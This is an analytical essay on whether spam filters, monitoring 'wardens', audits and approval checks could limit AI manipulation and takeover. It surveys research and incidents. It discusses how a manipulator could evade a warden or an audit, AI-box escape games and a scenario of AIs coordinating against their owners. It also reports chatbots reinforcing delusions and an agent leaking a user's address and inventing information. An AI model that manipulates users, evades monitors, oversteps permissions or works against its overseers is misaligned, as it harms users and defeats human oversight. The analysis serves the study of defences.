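In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the AI model. Phishing was one of their examples. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, not the text, and the model that writes the email never sees it. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails would be to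 make it refuse to write emails at all.

They concluded that the best defences are at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material, which they thought models should refuse to make because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also thought that companies running models for customers could usefully look for misuse afterwards, because it is easier to spot across hundreds of requests from one account than in a single request.

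Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections make sense in the model and others in the systems around it, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. For example, an AI writing one email has little information about its purpose, but an AI that has spent three weeks pretending to love someone and now suggests an investment has most of the relevant context. Some models already refuse to mislead people, as GPT-5.2 mostly did in the conspiracy experiments. Rescorla rates such safeguards as modestly effective on models that companies host, but a determined attacker can use a downloadable model instead.

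Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about people who misuse AI. If a superintelligence ran a campaign for its own purposes, the model would be the attacker. Making the model safe would prevent the campaign, and the email scanner would be the fallback.

### AI that warns the listener

A defence can also work during the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a second AI, the warden, which reads the conversation and privately warns the user about manipulation. The warden can't block anything, and the user can ignore its warnings.

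The study had 120 participants, each of whom made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which business strategy to present, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator.

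The warden also made people too cautious. When the AI was honest, users were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision with a warden than without. This matters a lot if most AI advice is honest. Suppose 100 conversations in 10,000 are manipulative. The warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. If the two mistakes did equal harm, a warden would be worth having only if about one conversation in five was manipulative. If a manipulated decision did 100 times as much harm as the other mistake, as it might when someone's life savings are at stake, one in 400 would be enough. Some false alarms were fairly harmless, since users who didn't want to give the coding assistant a whole folder usually offered it a few files instead.

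Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models played the users, with wardens of different strengths. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one, 12.8% with a medium one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The weak warden provided nearly nine-tenths as much protection as the strong one. That is good news for defenders who can't afford the best AI, though the simulated users were a poor guide to how real people behaved. Instructing the simulated users to be sceptical also worked about as well as some wardens, so part of the benefit may come from making users more suspicious in general.

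### Somewhat ahead and far ahead

Those percentages cover only a narrow range of differences in ability, so they don't show that the attacker's intelligence hardly matters. In one pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for manipulation by Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from the same company and period. The manipulators were told to pursue a goal and stay in character, and none had practised against a warden. A warden that helps against a somewhat smarter manipulator may be much less help against a far smarter one.

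The hiring decision hints at what might go wrong. The warden reduced the manipulator's success there by only 19 percentage points, which could be due to chance, compared with 38 to 45 points in the other three decisions. An honest adviser would also discuss the strengths and weaknesses of two candidates, and the warden often mistook honest discussion for steering. A much better manipulator might make all its conversations look like honest advice. It could say only true and helpful things, choosing which ones to say and when, and a warden strict enough to object would also have to object to good advice.

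So the essayist's prediction is plausible for an attacker a few months or a year ahead, at least where defenders control the channel and use what they know. It has very little support for an attacker that is far ahead. Filters and wardens would probably weaken the most against such an attacker, because they have to recognise what it is doing. Fees and account limits would weaken less, because the attacker would still have to pay for each text and find a phone number for each account, unless it broke into the provider's computers or people started the conversations themselves.

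## Routes to influence that spam filters and rate limits do not cover

Spam filters and rate limits mainly restrict unsolicited contact. An AI could avoid them by influencing people who come to it for help, writing from accounts that real people lend it, paying for promotion, or focusing on a few people with unusual access. Other checks apply to these routes, but some are weak.

### Assistants that people already use

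More than a billion people now use AI, and they start most of the conversations themselves. ChatGPT alone had a reported 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). The invented campaign in the first section needed 10,000 accounts and 20 days to engage 100,000 people. ChatGPT engages 8,000 times as many people every week without any fake accounts.

Most people who use an AI assistant want help with something specific, so they listen to the assistant mainly on that subject. The larger worry is that people who talk to one assistant for months may come to trust or depend on it.

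There is some evidence of such attachment. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users protested so strongly, many under the hashtag #keep4o, that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users. Some described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the model to "a friend of my heart".

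*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) about the loss of GPT-4o. Other complaints were practical. One user called the sudden loss a "huge blow to business", and paying customers objected to losing their choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, classified about 11% of roughly 57,000 posts as concerning collective action to keep the model. Both studies covered only people who posted about the loss, so they don't show what share of GPT-4o's users felt attached to it.

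*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers this attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. But there is no evidence that GPT-4o's replies included requests to campaign for the model, and people also campaign to save cancelled television programmes. OpenAI still ended developers' access to the model in February 2026.

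### Chatbots that reinforced delusions

Some vulnerable people have been harmed much more seriously. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed conversations from 19 users, often thousands of messages long, that the users or their relatives had reported as harmful. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged or helped to create. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) rated delusions as present in 102 of 185 reports, some first-hand and some from other people.

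*Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases from journalism, medical reports and legal filings. In one, a chatbot advised a man with delusions about living in a simulation to stop taking his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut off everyone he knew. In another, a 26-year-old woman developed psychosis centred on bringing back a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had also lost a lot of sleep and resumed taking a stimulant. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes the case of a 21-year-old British man whose chatbot "girlfriend" encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors had the messages as evidence.

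Nobody knows how often chatbots cause such harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a group that large, many people would show such signs in any given week even if they never used a chatbot.

These cases document harm, but any claim that the chatbots intended it is speculation. A simpler explanation is that they learned to agree with their users, because people tend to reward agreement. They also mostly amplified beliefs that users brought to the conversation or developed through it. An operator who wanted millions of people to adopt one particular belief would need much more control than that.

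### More time instead of more skill

Barnes makes a similar distinction in the GPT-3-era essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. Barnes thought instilling a chosen belief would be much harder than producing the kinds of delusion that brain damage or drugs can cause, but suspected that people's sense of whom to trust might be easier to manipulate.

The essay describes three kinds of persuasive AI. For each, Barnes guessed the probability that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce it at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning.

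| Kind of AI | Effect on about half of the people who use it | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for at least a few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They ask it for advice before asking friends, and let it filter their news | 30% |

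Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". The companion and the assistant would mainly need a lot of the user's time, which human persuaders rarely get. Barnes therefore argued that an AI no better at persuasion than people could still have a large effect.

A long relationship could also make up for persuasion fading. Barnes pointed out that a persuader doesn't have to convince someone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off. This remains unproven, and the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks had little effect.

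A company could also collect far more training data than researchers have used so far. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is over 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, leaving people somewhat, but not drastically, worse at reasoning together. Barnes also thought the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems seeking power because they have the wrong goals.

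These scenarios support the argument that scale and control of infrastructure matter more than persuasive skill. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues that AI systems could prevail by sheer numbers. Whoever runs a popular assistant chooses its model, its hidden instructions and the sources it searches. An average persuader in that position can speak to more people than a brilliant one limited to 50 new contacts a day. An AI wouldn't need to be persuasive to reach that position, because companies deploy models that are useful.

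### Audits and rival assistants

Audits can look for manipulation that users don't notice. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots for behavior linked to delusions, and the team that studied the 19 sets of conversations released a tool for finding similar patterns in other chat logs. Auditors could test for political or commercial steering in a similar way.

Rare manipulation takes a lot of testing to find. If an assistant steers people in one conversation out of 1,000, an auditor has to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example, and then has to recognise it. An assistant that steers only certain users would be harder to catch, as would one that can tell when it is being tested. Auditors could avoid alerting the assistant by examining real conversations instead, but those contain private information.

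Competition between assistants is a less formal check. Someone who doubts one assistant's advice can ask another company's assistant the same question, and journalists can compare the assistants' answers to thousands of questions. This helps only if people think to ask and the rivals don't share the same bias. Someone who regards an assistant as a close friend is less likely to look for a second opinion. In Barnes's assistant scenario, people also become locked in to one product, which would weaken the check further.

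### Agents that write as their users

Personal agents also contact other people. Meta's agent Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, can send emails, fill in forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). People had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November (Reuters, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). OpenAI's agents, called dots, work across whatever apps the user connects and became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

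When an agent writes from its user's own account, the message benefits from that person's reputation with both spam filters and recipients, because the account has years of normal activity and the name is familiar. Outlook's separate cap on new recipients doesn't apply to people the user has emailed before. If 10 million agents each wrote to five of their user's contacts, they would send 50 million messages without any account coming near its daily limit.

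The documented problems with Muse look like mistakes, and none resembles such a campaign. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived late at night.

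Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* adds that the buyer had brought his wife and daughter, and that Robb, who wasn't home, got a negative rating. Robb had given Muse the address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" when it asked for permission to run the listing. He later told Muse to stop sharing the address, but when he had friends test it, Muse sent the address again.

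Reuters also saw internal Meta posts reporting that Muse had accessed encrypted personal messages, invented information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed meant for other people.

Criminals can exploit a person's reputation by hijacking their account. In October 2024, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam, according to a Reuters investigation of Meta that appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A former army officer who had worked with the recruiter lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues also lost money. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it offline.

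The main check on agents is the user's approval. In OpenAI's example, a dot notices a price cut and starts a refund request once the user agrees. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before dots act. But an agent that asks about every message saves its user little time, so people will be tempted to choose "Allow Always", as Robb did. A more practical rule would require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as making a large payment or giving out a home address.

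Other companies can refuse to deal with agents. Amazon blocked Muse from its website, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The company that runs the agents can also stop them all at once, which nobody can do with the accounts of 10 million independent people. A shutdown protects well against a hacker who takes over some of the agents, but poorly if the company itself, or an AI it no longer controls, is behind the campaign.

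### Buying attention

An operator with enough money can pay a platform to deliver its messages. The articles in the Pulitzer Prizes collection cite internal documents from late 2024 in which Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is roughly $1.30 per thousand showings, so showing an advert once to each of 100 million people would cost about $130,000.

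Another document projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. A Meta spokesman called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He added that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such adverts in 2025.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. By the formula for spam filters, that threshold is right only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as harmful as leaving a scammer in business, which is hard to justify. Meta charged higher prices to likely scammers who fell below the threshold, which discourages scams with thin profits but wouldn't stop an operator with a large budget.

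Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that a platform's willingness to stop abuse can matter as much as its ability to detect it. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta's spokesman said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

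A 2025 document also barred the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, though the spokesman denied that this was a hard limit. Even very capable defences are of little use if the company that owns them restricts them to protect its revenue.

A superintelligence could also pay people to help it, just as the influencers who promoted articles favourable to the AI industry were probably paid. But people are riskier to use than software, because they can refuse, demand more money or tell a journalist.

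Spending controls limit both adverts and recruitment. Chen and colleagues' highest estimate for chatbots is $74 per persuaded voter. At that rate, an agent that can spend $1,000 a month would gain about 13 supporters each month, while a $100 million budget would buy about 1.35 million. Platforms can verify who is paying for an advert, and banks can question unusual payments. A cap on an agent's own account does not limit money that the agent earns or steals elsewhere.

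### A few people with access

An AI could instead concentrate on the few people who control something important, such as the computers it runs on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested a version of this idea in 2002 with a role-play called the AI-box experiment. He was answering people who thought an advanced AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with a human guard.

Yudkowsky played the AI, and someone who doubted that any AI could talk its way out played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The AI could make any argument, but Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or make real threats. A release counted only if the gatekeeper made it knowingly. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He won both. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, some with thousands of dollars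 at stake. He won the first of these three and lost the other two.

Neither player may reveal what was said. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a transcript and insist that they would have answered differently. But the secrecy also keeps anyone else from knowing what persuaded the gatekeepers. It might have been an argument that would work on a real guard, or one that works only in a game, such as the claim that losing would make others take the danger more seriously.

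Three wins in five games is also very little data. Yudkowsky's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and even that range assumes the games were a fair sample. They weren't, because the gatekeepers volunteered and only one person played the AI.

Others have since played the AI box game. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports a win in each role, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat. Players choose whether to publish their results, so counting these accounts wouldn't give a reliable success rate.

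Yudkowsky himself calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be. It might persuade people who resisted Yudkowsky, but a real guard would have much more to lose than $20 and could walk away from the conversation. Ordinary fraud, such as business email compromise, is better evidence that targeting a few well-placed people can be profitable.

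The rules of the role-play let one gatekeeper make the decision alone, so the results are weak evidence about a system that requires several people to agree. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of convincing any one person, and each person decides independently. If all three members of a committee must agree, its chance falls to 22%. If a majority is enough, its chance rises from 60% to 65%, because it can fail to convince one member and still succeed.

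Real committee members don't decide independently. An argument that convinces one may convince the others, and a convinced member may help persuade the rest. But members who compare their conversations may discover that the AI has told them different things. Yudkowsky suggested a version of the game in which the AI can talk secretly to each gatekeeper, who may then report the conversation to the others, but he left it to others to try.

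The number of people with access also matters. If any one of 1,000 employees could release the AI, and it had a 1% chance of persuading each of them, it would almost certainly persuade at least one. Requiring any two employees to act together would hardly help, since the AI could expect to persuade about ten. Giving access to only a few people and requiring all of them to agree would be much safer. Approaching all 1,000 employees would still be risky for the AI, because about 990 would refuse and any of them could report it.

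## Does intelligence alone decide outcomes?

An AI's chance of persuading a committee depends on the committee's voting rule as well as the AI's skill. The 2021 essay that led to the argument about spam filters made the broader claim that intelligence gives much less power over the world than people who think a lot about AI tend to assume.

The view it attacked has a strong form, in which enough intelligence defeats any obstacle, and a weak form, in which intelligence is the largest single advantage anyone can have but its owner can still lose. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short piece with the same title as his later book, comes close to the weak form. It attributes humanity's dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth, and calls brain power arguably the main limit on the pace of progress.

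The claim that intelligence alone decides every outcome is false if taken literally. *General intelligence*, a reference article from the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample. Someone picks a long random string and publishes only its hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the string. If the method is secure, no mind that fits inside the physical universe can work backwards from the hash to the string. Such a mind might still trick the owner into revealing the string.

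Few people who worry about AI would dispute that. But the 2021 commenter wrote that "all you need is superintelligence and an internet connection" to hack into systems or con millions of people. That claim is much closer to the strong form than the weak one.

The essay argues against both forms from four premises: physical processes limit the speed of discovery, power is entrenched, only a person can understand people, and intelligence helps mainly in contests against other intelligence.

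### Work that thinking can't speed up

The essay imagines physicists who need niobium, a metal, for an experiment. However well they think, the next shipment takes four days to arrive, and if the results are disappointing, they have to wait until next month for money to buy more. Science consists of thousands of such rounds of waiting and testing, so perfect thinking would speed it up only somewhat.

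Another commenter compared this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a computation can run when more processors share the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people working with AI, with the novel part of a task as the part that stays slow. If a share *x* of the time can't be shortened, and the rest of the work goes *k* times as fast,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ *k*)

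As *k* grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ *x* but never exceeds it. The commenter wrote the limit as 1 ÷ (1 − *x*), which would be correct only if *x* were the share that *can* go faster.

Suppose the experiment takes 20 days, four of them spent waiting for niobium, so *x* = 0.2. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the other 16 days to 1.6, and the project takes 5.6 days, or 3.6 times as fast. Thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking leaves the four days of waiting, so the limit is five. (The commenter's formula would have given 1.25.)

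The usual reply is that better thinking can shrink *x*. A smarter physicist might order the metal early, design an experiment that used materials already on hand, or find the answer in old data. If that cut the wait to one day, the limit would rise from five times the original speed to 20 times. Yudkowsky has suggested that a sufficiently intelligent observer might be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. But to confirm a theory when several fit the data, someone has to make an observation that tells them apart, though a better thinker would need fewer such observations.

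*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a modern version of this argument for AI research. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, and has unlimited computing power, human labour still limits total research to

most research possible = *L* ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *L* is the amount of human labour, and *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When *σ* is 0, extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

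| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit when *σ* = 0 | Limit when *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times human research | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

Making the AI faster at the tasks it can already do doesn't raise these limits, but extending it to more tasks raises them a lot. Economists disagree about which effect will be stronger. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back growth. It also reviews one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

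The essay is right that physical processes limit what thinking can do, but it cannot show that the limit is low. Its historical evidence is that physics has slowed down even though, by the essayist's rough count, the pool of potential scientists has grown at least a hundredfold since the early twentieth century. This doesn't settle the question, because it is evidence about adding more people of ordinary human ability, and the remaining problems may also be harder.

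Some parts of a persuasion campaign are slow, such as the weeks a new account needs to earn a higher sending limit. An AI could open its accounts early, but it would find it harder to avoid waiting months to learn whether people had stayed persuaded.

### Kings, chief executives and conquerors

The essay illustrates entrenched power with a king who has ten sons and 100 million subjects. The bravest and smartest son inherits the throne, although more than a million subjects are braver and smarter. Being one of the ten candidates mattered far more than being clever, though someone who notices that kings are clever might conclude that cleverness made them kings. Similarly, an AI that traded 20% better than anyone on Wall Street would still lack a big bank's money and its influence over regulators.

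Among humans, intelligence helps, but it doesn't look like the largest advantage. The NZ Herald cites a study of Swedish data, led by Renée Adams, in which the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability. If intelligence had nothing to do with power, the median chief executive would be near the middle of the population. But about one person in six is at least that able, and hardly any of them run a large company. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an AI Impacts critique of arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

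Small groups sometimes overturn an established power. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by exploiting timing, allying with discontented subject peoples and spreading terror. It argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight. But Cortés's local allies vastly outnumbered his own soldiers, and smallpox killed a great many defenders. His victory is better evidence that an outsider can exploit an empire's divisions than that superior thinking is enough to win.

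A more basic weakness of the premise about entrenched power, when applied to AI, is that it assumes the AI is an outsider, but banks, governments and large companies are the most likely buyers of advanced AI. Their power would protect them from an outsider's AI and also give their own AI many resources to use.

### Whether it takes a human to understand humans

The essay expressed doubt that a machine could ever be charming, because people use their own brains to simulate each other and nobody could yet properly simulate even a worm's nervous system.

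This was a fairly reasonable guess in 2021. Hackenburg and colleagues report that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and couldn't match professional debaters. But later evidence has weakened the premise. In their own experiments, AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in text. In the first two studies, its lead over the human persuaders held on all ten political issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners they examined. They estimate that a new persuader from any of the human groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating it.

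The AI may still not understand people in the essay's sense. Its lead came from writing many more facts in the same time, and disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. But the experiments show that a persuader doesn't need a human brain to simulate the listener, at least in a short typed conversation.

Longer relationships may be different. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans with a financial incentive at persuading people to choose particular answers in an online quiz, whether those answers were right or wrong. However, its influence waned over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. In the week-long test of romance-baiting, by contrast, participants trusted the AI more than the human operators. Neither experiment provides much evidence about newer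 models or about persuasion in person, where, according to the essay, facial expressions and even smell give humans an advantage.

### Why mathematics is different from persuasion

The essayist accepted that intelligence wins at chess but thought it was useful mainly in contests against other intelligence, where incumbents start with an advantage. The essayist's evidence was that the best programmers mostly work for internet companies, which compete to sell people things, rather than for companies that develop drugs or materials. The commenter replied that salaries show where slightly more intelligence brings in the most revenue. An employer may pay more for intelligence without making better use of it.

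Many problems also involve no opponent. *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the same human ability cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and cultivated wheat. Yudkowsky also lists achievements that sound absurd when all are promised from a single source, including a visit to Mars, cures for cancer and ageing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI has since solved some famous problems in mathematics, but nobody has yet visited Mars or cured ageing.

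Amdahl's law helps explain why mathematics came first. In mathematics, thinking is nearly the whole task, so *x* is close to zero. An AI can fail a million times without using materials or taking up anyone's time. When it succeeds, a computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

Progress in mathematics also depends unusually heavily on the best single mind. AI Impacts imagines a scale of difficulty on which several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Those people couldn't solve a level 10 problem by working together either, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass all of humanity combined. Most large projects depend less on the ability of one person. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

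Persuasion needs the cooperation of other people. A listener can ignore a sound argument, or disbelieve it because of who is making it. A provider can close the AI's account, and each failed attempt may produce a complaint that makes the next one harder. AI Impacts describes one possible future in which adverts get much better but resistance to them soon does too, though it guesses that AI has a lot of room to outdo people. AI's success in mathematics refutes the claim that intelligence is good for little except contests, but it is a poor guide to how well AI would do when other people can refuse to cooperate.

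### People, chimpanzees and cockroaches

Comparing clever people with average people may be a mistake, because on Yudkowsky's view the relevant comparison is between humans and other species. Charisma comes from the brain, and humans invented guns and money, so he rejects the claims that success takes more than intelligence and that intelligence is no match for a gun. An observer five million years ago who saw our ancestors without claws, armour or venom would not have guessed that their descendants would reach the Moon.

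*General intelligence* compares this with trying to build the first aeroplane. A designer should ask how birds stay in the air at all, and would learn little from measuring why some pigeons fly faster than others. On this argument, studying Swedish chief executives teaches us little about a superintelligence. Differences in IQ between people are tiny beside the difference between people and chimpanzees, and a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

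The essayist answered that intelligence is one evolutionary niche among many. Bears are strong, eat almost anything and can go for months without food, but a bear three times the size wouldn't necessarily do better. Cockroaches are thriving as a species and will probably outlive us.

Cockroaches do well in our kitchens, which is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is best for survival. But the example doesn't show that they have control, since they have no say in whether we demolish the building. People worry about a superintelligence because it might make decisions of that kind about us, and the survival of some humans would be little comfort.

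A stronger objection is that individual intelligence doesn't explain human power very well. AI Impacts compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from discoveries that people have shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and he can trade and coordinate with millions of others. *Limits to Learning* makes a similar argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how cultures learn. People with brains much like ours lived for most of human history without metal tools, so the brain alone can't have been enough to produce them.

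This weakens the analogy for a lone AI that is somewhat smarter than a person, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has read most of what humans have written and can run as many copies working together. AI Impacts itself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. It also doubts that differences between people are as small as the species argument requires. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800.

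In the species comparison, humans defeated lions without persuading them or growing better claws. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of us as Yudkowsky fears, it might likewise use a method other than mass email, one that defences on every channel we know wouldn't cover.

### Authority, trust and water pipes

People disagree partly because they define "intelligence" differently. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts an interview podcast, recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, and Patel concedes that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under this definition, intelligence decides outcomes because whoever gets their way counts as intelligent. If intelligence instead means skill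 with abstract ideas, and it alone decides outcomes, physicists should be running the world, but they aren't.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Intelligence matters more for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and acquired an empire. Patel also cites a strong correlation between countries' average IQ and their success, but wealth also pays for the food and schooling that raise test scores, which weakens this evidence. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

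In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related argument about putting plans into practice. He describes an engineer at a leading AI firm who predicted that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and armed gangs may profit from reselling water. Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligence might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

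That conclusion goes too far. Some cities do build water systems despite such opposition, often because somebody designs a compromise, finds the money and persuades enough of the people who could block the project. An AI that was better at these tasks would succeed more often, but it still couldn't persuade an armed gang to give up a profitable business by explaining the benefits of clean water.

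An AI that works through other people also has to rely on what they tell it. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus compares such an AI to Vladimir Putin, who planned the invasion of Ukraine with a few advisers and received reports from subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. People would also try to cheat a scheming AI, much as Uber and Lyft drivers, in another of Elkus's examples, colluded to trick the companies' pricing software into raising fares. Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes stories of an AI takeover.

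*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* answers doubts like these with examples of what humans have managed. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss got two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a phone. The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his empire from prison. The essay argues that if people can do this, we should expect stranger things from a superintelligence.

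Readers of the essay found ordinary explanations for both examples. Surrounded robbers often do best by surrendering, so Voss may have persuaded them to do what was already in their interest. They also had a strong reason to stay on the line, unlike someone who gets a call from a stranger. Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the guards, which fits the argument about entrenched power better than the one about intelligence. Another reader replied that an AI could have all such skills at once and run many copies of itself. That argument is stronger than either example, but it is mainly about breadth and numbers.

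### Three hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. The essay assumes that AIs have no superhuman powers of persuasion and are only about as capable as people who work remotely. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity.

The number of AIs follows from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

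10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running a copy took as much as before, there would be 300,000 copies, about as many workers as a very large company has. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also notes that the effort spent on coordination grows with the square of a team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 workers form 499,500. Identical copies would probably need to explain less to each other than people do, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes.

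AI Impacts raises the separate objection that people would own these workers. The owners would normally keep the wages and choose the tasks, so the AIs wouldn't build up resources of their own. Karnofsky's scenario avoids this partly by assuming that AIs throughout the economy are working together against their owners. The AIs would also need some property that nobody could shut down, and Karnofsky suggests they could get it by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. They would still have to persuade people, but only a few rather than millions.

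If the AIs controlled their earnings, limits on unsolicited contact would matter much less, because they could buy advertising and pay staff as any rich company does. If 1% of the 300 million copies each earned $50,000 a year, their combined income would be $150 billion, about 800 times what American campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms.

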